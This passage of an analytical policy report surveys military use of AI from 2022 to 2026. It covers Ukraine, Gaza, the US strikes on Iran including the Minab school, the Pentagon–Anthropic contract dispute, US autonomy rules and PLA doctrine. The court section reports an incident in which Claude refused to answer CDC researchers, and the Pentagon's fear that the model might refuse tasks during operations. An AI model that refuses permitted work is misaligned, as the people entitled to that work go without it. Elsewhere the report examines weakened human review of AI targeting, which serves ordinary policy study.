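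Running more games does not fix this, because a thousand runs of one model measure its habits very precisely but cannot show whether people share them. In War on the Rocks, Panda and Reddie argue that a wargame's value lies largely in the judgement and experience of its human players. Comparisons within a single game are safer to use than its totals, since the same distortions affect both sides. For example, the finding that giving Red a goal ended its restraint is more useful than the number of bombs Red dropped.

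## What armies with AI did in war, 2022–2026

Since 2022 armies have used AI in real wars, with the fear and losses that wargames lack. Most of them say a person still approved each attack, but that person often had little time or bad information. The sharpest test of a fixed limit came when Anthropic, an American supplier, refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon ordered an end to its use of Claude, then relied on it for seven more months, including in a war with Iran.

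### Ukraine

No treaty limited autonomous weapons when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. At the time, pilots had to steer most small attack drones by live video until impact. Jamming tends to break the video link near the target, where the drone flies low and the enemy's jammers are close. Engineers on both sides responded with terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target while the picture is still good and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

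Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses between one and two drones per hit instead of nearly seven. Few commanders would give up that gain, but with terminal guidance the pilot can still choose the target and loses only the chance to call off the attack in the last seconds.

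Letting software find the target is a bigger step, and so far it has been less useful. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one company's estimate, but it is one of the few figures for 2026. Neither government publishes a count of attacks in which software chose the target.

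The fact that people choose targets in Ukraine is weak evidence of restraint, since they may be better than AI at spotting a camouflaged gun. Neither Ukraine nor Russia has promised to keep people in that role. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, said in 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a logical and inevitable next step. Russia has told the United Nations that each state should decide for itself how to keep human control, and its V2U drone can reportedly already choose its own targets.

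Russia and Ukraine have responded to jamming both with autonomy and with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The cable adds weight and limits the drone's range, but it keeps the pilot in control until impact. An army that wanted to keep human approval could therefore do so despite jamming, at least over short distances.

Ukraine has also used partly autonomous drones against nuclear forces. On 1 June 2025 it launched 117 drones from trucks deep inside Russia at air bases that house nuclear-capable long-range bombers. Ukraine's security service said that software flew the drones along planned routes when they lost their signal. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use after an attack that would undermine its nuclear forces' ability to respond, but Russia retaliated with conventional missiles and drones. This is only mildly reassuring, because the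 raid left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched, so Russia had no reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

### Gaza

In Gaza, the number of targets put pressure on the people approving them. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the AI system Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man. They did this even though an early check had found the system wrong in about one case in ten.

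The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently. In both accounts a person approved every attack, but the accounts differ on how much that person checked. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot inspect the system.

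If the officers are right, Israel did not need to hurry as much as it did. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At three minutes each, it would take 1,850 hours, which ten officers could finish in about 23 eight-hour days. Three minutes may still be too little to decide whether to kill someone, but an army the size of Israel's could have found more reviewers to allow longer checks.

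Israel also loosened its rules on risk to civilians, a change separate from its use of software. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars with Hamas, the army had rarely accepted putting ten at risk. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had kept to the law. The timing fits Morrow's finding that states are most likely to break the laws of war on the first day. The looser rules and the longer list of targets reinforced each other, because software could suggest many low-ranking fighters whom the old rules would have made difficult to strike.

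### Venezuela and Iran

The United States used AI in two operations in early 2026. In January its forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude played some part, according to an Al Jazeera account relayed in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but what it did is not public.

More is known about Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. Military Times reported that Claude ran inside Maven, ranking targets by importance and drafting legal justifications for strikes.

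Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In April he told reporters that people were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. No public evidence contradicts his claim that people gave the final approval.

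#### The school at Minab

One of the first strikes shows that such approval can mean little. On 28 February, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, but *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, summarises the findings that officials described to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that did not feed the main targeting database.

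Intelligence staff, image specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the target, and they remained confident that it was a military site. After talks with Iran collapsed, they had only days to assess more than 1,000 possible targets. The Pentagon had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team looked at Minab.

In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said the mistake was human. The compound had probably been on a target list that people had built over decades, and software comparing old and new satellite images might have caught the error. But *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* (Hindustan Times) reports that Pentagon investigators found some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it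 is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

Both explanations can be true. People made the original error, and reviewers who were rushed and trusted the software then failed to catch it. Patriot crews showed the same automation bias in 2003, though they had a minute to decide and the Minab reviewers had days. By the standard set at the start of this report, humans controlled the pace of targeting in name but probably not in practice. Iran did not force the United States to hurry, since Washington chose when the war began and could have started with fewer targets.

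### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Just before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon ordered its forces to stop using Claude because of a dispute about two sentences in a contract.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, had no technical means of enforcing these limits, and could not alter or switch off a model it had delivered.

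#### The demand

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

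The Pentagon's most practical objection came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who said that no commander under missile attack could wait for Anthropic's permission. According to Michael, the company's leaders had told officials in December that the Pentagon would have to call in real time to get an exception to either ban. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage rules.

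The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to Trump, argued that a company should not become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This democratic principle is sound as far as it goes, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else, and the two sides mainly disagreed about what else the government may do.

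#### The government's measures

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for firms that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government, which would mean treating Claude as essential rather than as a danger.

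Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The attack on Iran began on 28 February. Hegseth formally signed the designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

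#### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In April the federal appeals court in Washington cited the war when it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' concern about managing the military's access to vital technology "during an active military conflict".

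On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and had given Anthropic no chance to respond first. The law she was applying covers sabotage by an adversary, and she found no sign that Anthropic was one. The Pentagon had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

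The Washington court ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, because it was applying the other law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough under this law that Claude might refuse to work during an operation, even without hostile intent. As evidence, the judges cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin's order describes what seems to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and notes that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

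The majority also pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A model that refuses a task might stop a soldier, which a contract term cannot do. The government therefore has more reason to remove a supplier before a crisis when that supplier's limits are more likely to work during one.

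#### Where the dispute stands

The Pentagon said on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The BBC reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon had still been using Claude in operations against Iran the week before (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline). Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed how hard it is to remove a model once it is part of a larger system.

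Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies will avoid building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to the rehearing, because it has overturned similar rulings that favored the government before (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The designation remains in force.

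#### Whether the limit survived

Anthropic kept its two bans and lost the military as a customer. The military still used Claude for more than seven months after Hegseth's order, and was at war for much of that time. A supplier's limit can apparently stay in place after an order to get rid of it, for longer than a crisis over Taiwan might last. Nobody outside the military can tell whether the military obeyed the bans during those months, because Anthropic had no way to check.

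The Pentagon has other suppliers, including Google, xAI and OpenAI. OpenAI says that its contracts rule out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepted those words from OpenAI, its objection to Anthropic was probably as much about who decides on the limits as about autonomous weapons. That would fit Lin's finding of retaliation. The limit may also have survived in substance at OpenAI, depending on how the Pentagon interprets "direct".

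The most important use of AI in Iran was ranking targets for people to approve, which neither company's ban covers. The dispute was over mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that act on their own. Both sides accepted the use of Claude to rank targets, and the military was already using it heavily for that.

### Leaving the mine and cluster munitions bans

The wars in Ukraine and Iran put pressure on informal rules and contracts, while five of Russia's neighbours abandoned formal treaties. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 landmine ban, which forbids its members to use, make or keep anti-personnel mines. All five had left by February 2026. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area.

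They left because Russia belongs to neither treaty and has used both weapons heavily in Ukraine, and because mines help a small country defend itself against a large army crossing its border. Finland had destroyed more than a million mines to comply with the ban. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay, so the threat did not make leaving inevitable.

The landmine treaty has a rule to stop members from leaving in the middle of a war. A member must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, it cannot leave until the war is over. The rule failed in its first real test. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of leaving it, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

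These treaty withdrawals are a bad sign for limits that only one side keeps, which also worried Robert Work when he considered a less scrupulous competitor. They are weaker evidence about limits that both sides keep, because Russia never offered its neighbours any restraint to reciprocate. The treaties at least required members to leave openly. A leader's spoken promise about AI has no notice period, so an army could secretly abandon it overnight.

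### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days with large numbers of drones. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck nine sites on 7 May that it described as terrorist bases. It said it had deliberately avoided Pakistan's armed forces. But on 8 May it attacked Pakistani air defences, including at Lahore, and by 10 May each side was firing missiles at the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

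India said Pakistan sent between 300 and 400 drones in a single night. Pakistan said it shot down dozens of Indian drones, including Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area and can home in on radar signals. India credited an automated network called Akashteer with coordinating its air defences. There is no good public evidence that either side let software choose targets more freely as the fighting grew.

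Drones let both governments attack without losing pilots, and Lin-Greenberg's wargames suggest that this made retaliation milder. But the fighting still escalated within three days to strikes on major bases. The drones may have contributed to the escalation by exposing air defences before the missile strikes.

A 1988 agreement that bars India and Pakistan from attacking each other's nuclear facilities apparently held. The two countries exchange lists of these facilities every January. India denied rumours that it had hit a nuclear site in the Kirana Hills, and the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no release of radiation. The agreement has the features that Schelling would have looked for. It names places, any attack on them would be obvious, and both countries would suffer if it collapsed. But it does not clearly protect the headquarters and communications that leaders use to control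 nuclear weapons, which would be the most tempting targets for AI-run cyberattacks.

### How far these cases transfer to Taiwan

None of these wars set two leading AI powers against each other.

| Case | Limit beforehand | What happened to it | Could the opponent reply in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | None agreed, but pilots steered drones to impact | Loosened step by step | Yes |
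| Israel in Gaza | The army's own rules on targets and civilian risk | Loosened on the first day | No |
| United States in Iran | A person approves every target | Held in name, with weak review | Hardly |
| India and Pakistan | No attacks on listed nuclear sites | Apparently held | Yes |

Hamas and Iran could not respond to AI-generated targeting with anything similar, so Israel and the United States had little reason to hold back for fear of retaliation. China could respond in kind and hit American bases in Japan just as quickly, which might make American leaders more careful about striking the mainland. That threat would also make delay riskier than it was against Iran, which had no way to win the air war while American lawyers reviewed targets.

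Ukraine is the better guide to war between armies that can hurt each other, but both sides there had years to change their drones. In a short war over Taiwan, forces would fight mostly with the software and rules they brought with them. Fighting at sea also removes one practical reason for keeping a person in charge, because warships are large, made of metal and hard to camouflage. Software that misses half the guns hidden in a Ukrainian wood might find ships quite reliably.

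An error like the one at Minab could easily happen in a war with China. American planners keep target lists for China too, and some of the entries are probably out of date. China has missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and it moves them. If reviewers had only days to check thousands of targets, they could approve a strike on a missile base that was listed as conventional but now held nuclear missiles.

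## What US and Chinese forces are being built and ordered to do, 2023–2026

In a short war over Taiwan, leaders could order only restraint that their forces could already carry out. Adding the operators, radio links and software that let drones wait for approval could take months, but removing the approval step may take only an order. Choices made before a crisis therefore limit how much restraint a leader can order, but do not guarantee that the leader will order any.

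The United States allows autonomous weapons after senior officials review them, with exceptions that cover much of what its forces would do in the first hours of a war. China publishes no comparable rules. Writers in its military newspaper insist that commanders make the final decision, but China's leader has removed most of the top commanders.

### What the American directive requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking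 Defense (2023).

The directive works mainly by making senior officials responsible for each new weapon. Three of them must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check that it has passed realistic tests and that it will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or ask for instructions. A substantial change to its software or its targets requires a new review.

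A weapon doesn't need this review if an operator picks its targets. Under the directive, sending drones against a particular flotilla in the Taiwan Strait counts as picking a target, but sending them against any ship of a certain class does not.

Several other uses of AI escape the review or the whole directive:

- The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, so it places no limit on an AI-run attack on China's nuclear command networks.
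- It does not apply to mines, or to systems that are not weapons. Software that only recommends targets, as Maven did in Iran, probably falls into the second group. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system.
- Weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks need no senior review, provided that they fire only at equipment and an operator can step in.
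- The same exemption covers weapons that defend drones and uncrewed boats.

The last exemption allows something close to the scenario that worried Altmann and Sauer, in which two automated forces patrol near each other and one misreads the other. An American drone boat could legally fire by itself at a Chinese drone while an operator watched from far away. If jamming then cut the link, the operator could not intervene, and the boat would stop only if its designers had made it hold fire when it lost contact.

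The directive also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in "cases of urgent military need", and a crisis over Taiwan would qualify. A waiver leaves the basic requirement for human judgment in place but removes the officials who check that a weapon meets it. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, which appears in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Notification might discourage casual use of the waiver, but it would be unlikely to stop a deputy secretary from using it if US ships were under attack.

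Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that can attack without a human in the loop.

### Orders to move faster

In January 2026 Hegseth told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects followed the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the guidelines, and officials on three did not know whether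 anyone would keep monitoring the system once troops had it. Ten projects are too few to generalise from, and some were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and a war would leave no time to hire and train the rest.

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December. It may have finished one without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

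The memorandum does not make clear whether the new rules will be looser. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for AI that people can monitor and correct. It also says that companies must not be able to switch off or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, the kind of power the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told senators in May that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He wanted the rules to distinguish between levels of risk. One of his examples was a planned space-based interceptor that might hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of its launch, leaving almost no time to get human approval.

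Senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rushed revision would cut testing. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that accidents with autonomous weapons could lead allies to restrict American use of their bases, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such accidents. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. It probably does, but the answers to the GAO suggest that some project teams are not set up to find out whether their weapons are reliable.

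In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets, but did not release the document. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes a shift from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems".

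In this report's terms, that would be a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop." The chapter is about the future and is not an order to make the change now. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement is compatible with the chapter, but planners who expect to remove the approval step have less reason to pay for the staff and radio links needed to keep it.

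### A command for autonomous weapons

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. The project's leaders aim to have the command working by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon believes China expects to be able to win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, three months after that target.

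The command does not exist yet. According to National Law Review, the president can create it under current law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special buying powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the head of the House Armed Services Committee has cast doubt on that legislation. Funding is also uncertain. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its existing autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in a single year.

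Even without the new command, the project will influence which drones the military buys. Its leaders promised in a letter that "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. This is a sensible way to avoid buying drones that do not work. But a drone that carries on after losing its radio link will score more hits than one that turns back, so the competition will favour drones that carry on unless the organisers also score drones on whether they obey limits.

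The letter also promises regional commanders more freedom to choose their mix of systems. The commander in the Pacific, where distances are long and jamming would be heavy, could end up with more autonomous weapons than the commander in Europe.

### Massed drones in the Taiwan Strait

American planners hope to slow an invasion of Taiwan with large numbers of drones in the air, on the water and below it. Admiral Samuel Paparo, as head of US Indo-Pacific Command, told The Washington Post in 2024 that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" for a month to give other forces time to arrive. In 2023 the Pentagon had launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones by August 2025. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, warned of "immense technological and personnel challenges". Replicator reportedly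 delivered hundreds of drones by the deadline.

Such a plan needs a lot of autonomy, but not necessarily in choosing targets. The strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a fleet moving at 15 knots would take nearly five hours to cross. If the fleet had 300 ships and each took three minutes to review, ten officers could review them all in 90 minutes. If ten drones attacked each ship, approving the ship as a target once would cover all ten.

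The main problem with sending 3,000 drones at once is steering them. Giving each drone its own pilot would take 3,000 pilots, and jamming would cut many of the links, so the drones have to fly themselves, avoid each other and divide up the targets. An officer can still approve the target before launch, but the drone then has to find a ship that has moved.

A drone that hits the wrong ship in the middle of an invasion fleet has probably still hit an enemy. But the PLA has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries. Software trained to recognise warships would miss some troop carriers, and software set to attack ferries might sink one full of civilians. This is a good reason for an officer to choose particular ships while that is still possible.

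If Chinese missiles destroyed the command posts and cut off satellite pictures in the first hour, nobody could pick out a particular flotilla to attack. The remaining option would be a standing instruction to attack any landing ship in the strait. Under the directive, a drone that could follow that instruction would be an autonomous weapon, so senior officials would need to have approved it before the war unless it had a waiver.

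DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not say which weapons had gone through the Pentagon's review of lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was still saying little about the review in 2026, so China has no public American limit to match.

### What Congress may write into law

A Senate committee approved draft rules on autonomous weapons in June 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The rules would put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and specify more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses"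 of the technology.

If an American weapon hit a Chinese ship by mistake during a crisis, Washington could use the records to find out what had happened, and might even show Beijing the evidence. But a government would be reluctant to hand over data showing how its weapons recognise ships.

The draft would also ban the use of AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The US defence law for fiscal year 2025 already contains a weaker provision, which states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but does not prohibit any use of AI. Neither text stops AI from analysing warnings or suggesting nuclear targets. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

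None of this was law by early December. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its version in July, but the Senate did not get enough votes to begin debating its own. Democrats blocked the Senate bill largely over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, so the delay is weak evidence of how much support the AI rules have.

### What the PLA writes about machines and commanders

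China's military wants to build AI into every part of fighting, from sensors to command, which it calls "intelligentized" warfare. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) traces how a 2020 textbook from China's National Defense University made this the dominant model of future war. RAND (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals linked to the military and describes intelligentized warfare as a top priority of Xi Jinping.

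Gregory Allen, an American analyst, reported in 2019 that Chinese officials and scholars had also warned that AI could cause misperceptions and unintended escalation. Articles in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, have warned that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at less important targets, and that a system that scores well in tests can still perform badly in battle.

The best evidence on the PLA's public position comes from a search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 by Lim, a professor of international relations (*China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, 2026). The number of articles that gave human commanders the final say over operations using AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

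The number of articles linking AI to command also roughly tripled, so the share stressing the commander's role did not rise much. Still, the writers kept stressing that role as enthusiasm for AI grew.

Lim cautions that the counts come from a keyword search and that PLA Daily prints only what the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that runs the armed forces, allows. The articles therefore show an official position, not what officers believe. Some of them accept weapons that act alone within set bounds, provided the commander can intervene. So "the commander decides", like the American phrase about appropriate judgment, could describe an officer who approves every shot or one who switches on a swarm and monitors it.

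Some Chinese practice fits the official position. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes an AI program at a PLA college that commands forces in simulated wars but is confined to the laboratory, because China forbids AI from leading its armed forces. That ban would still allow drones that pick their own targets.

### The purge and who may decide

In January 2026 China announced investigations into General Zhang Youxia, the PLA's most senior officer, and General Liu Zhenli, who ran its operational planning. By August only two of the seven seats on the Central Military Commission were filled, one by Xi Jinping and the other by Zhang Shengmin, a discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts had permanent holders.

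The purge could affect delegation in opposite ways. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may refuse to act without orders, which would make local commanders less likely to loosen a limit on their own. But if every important question goes to Xi and a small staff, they could delay decisions in the first hours of a war. The easiest way to avoid those delays would be to approve broad rules in advance and let officers and software apply them.

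Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul studied thousands of PLA procurement requests. They think China's leaders, who consider their officer corps weak and inexperienced, may use AI to compensate. Lim, who discusses their work, found almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily. The idea could still be right, because the commission controls the newspaper and would be unlikely to let it report that Xi trusted software more than generals.

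Lim's most original argument is that frightened officers exaggerate how ready their units are, and the software that advises commanders learns from those reports. The newspaper discusses both false reporting and the quality of AI training data, but Lim found no article that linked the purge to bad data. False reports should do much less harm to systems that rely on cameras and radar, such as most targeting software. Bad data is therefore more likely to lead people to make an overconfident decision to start a war than to cause a drone to attack the wrong ship.

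The PLA's practice of collective command is another check. According to T2COM (2025), a US Army command that studies foreign forces, party committees in army units vote on major decisions, and both the commander and the political officer are supposed to accept the result. But the rules let officers decide for themselves in an emergency. No unit could hold a vote while missiles were in the air, so this human step would be much more likely to continue during a blockade than during a bombardment.

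### Chinese systems on show

China has shown many uncrewed weapons but revealed little about how they choose targets. A parade in Beijing in September 2025 included large uncrewed submarines and drones built to fly alongside crewed fighters. In January 2026, state television reported that one soldier could supervise a swarm of more than 200 drones.

If that report is accurate, the soldier cannot be steering them. One person also couldn't review 200 separate targets quickly, since at 20 seconds each it would take more than an hour. The soldier might still choose a single target area and leave the rest to software, or the swarm might only be scouting, and we can't tell which from a parade or a television film.

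China has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, it called for a ban only on weapons that combine several extreme features, including being impossible to stop once started. Few militaries would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

### Where a person would still decide

The table sets the two countries side by side on the five uses of AI that matter most in a crisis.

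| Use of AI | United States | China | What is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch decisions | Policy keeps a person in charge; a legal ban is unfinished | Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should decide | How much AI shapes the warnings leaders see |
| Cyberattack on nuclear command | Directive 3000.09 does not apply | No published rule | Targets, and who may order an attack |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Allowed after senior review, with exemptions and a waiver | No published rule; official writing stresses the commander | Which weapons can attack without approval |
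| Pace and volume of targeting | A person approves; no public minimum time | Official writing gives commanders the final say | How long reviewers take |
| Most advanced general models | Orders call for wide and rapid use | The PLA is buying AI for cyber operations and decision support | Which tasks the models perform |

Human control over nuclear launch is the restraint most likely to last. Both governments have endorsed it, it needs no new equipment, and neither government gains much by removing it as long as its missiles could survive a first strike. The risk comes earlier, from software that might warn a leader that an attack is under way.

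For close-in ship defence, both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, and a captain who expected an attack would switch them on. Leaders who wanted to prevent an accident would do better to keep their ships apart than to ask crews to approve each shot.

Drones that hunt ships fall in between, and decisions about them over the next year could matter most. American officials could still require that the drones attack only ships an officer has picked, make that approval expire, and train units to work that way. If they bought drones without a way to set these limits, a president could only launch them or keep them on the ground.

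Whether a person still decides may also depend on what the enemy does. American planners would be tempted to open a war by cutting the PLA's communications to keep its units from coordinating. But losing contact with Beijing is the kind of emergency in which Chinese officers' rules let them act alone, and any drones already in the air would follow the instructions they had when they lost contact.

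## Promises and crisis channels between Washington and Beijing, 2001–2026

A government whose drone has hit the wrong ship needs to reach its opponent quickly, but China has often refused to take calls in a crisis. Since 2024, the United States and China have made several promises about AI. The clearest, which both governments published, is to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The broadest, from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, covers "major military actions", but the only source for it is the US treasury secretary, and it appears in no joint text.

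### Unanswered calls

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane off Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed there without permission. American diplomats tried for hours to find anyone in authority who would discuss the collision. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until Washington delivered a letter saying it was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and the landing. The two militaries had signed an agreement on safety at sea in 1998, but it provided for regular meetings and was little use in an emergency.

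Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. China responded with the most dangerous exercise in years, firing missiles around and over the island. During the exercise, Beijing officially cancelled three sets of military talks with the United States, including those between regional commanders, and suspended talks on climate change.

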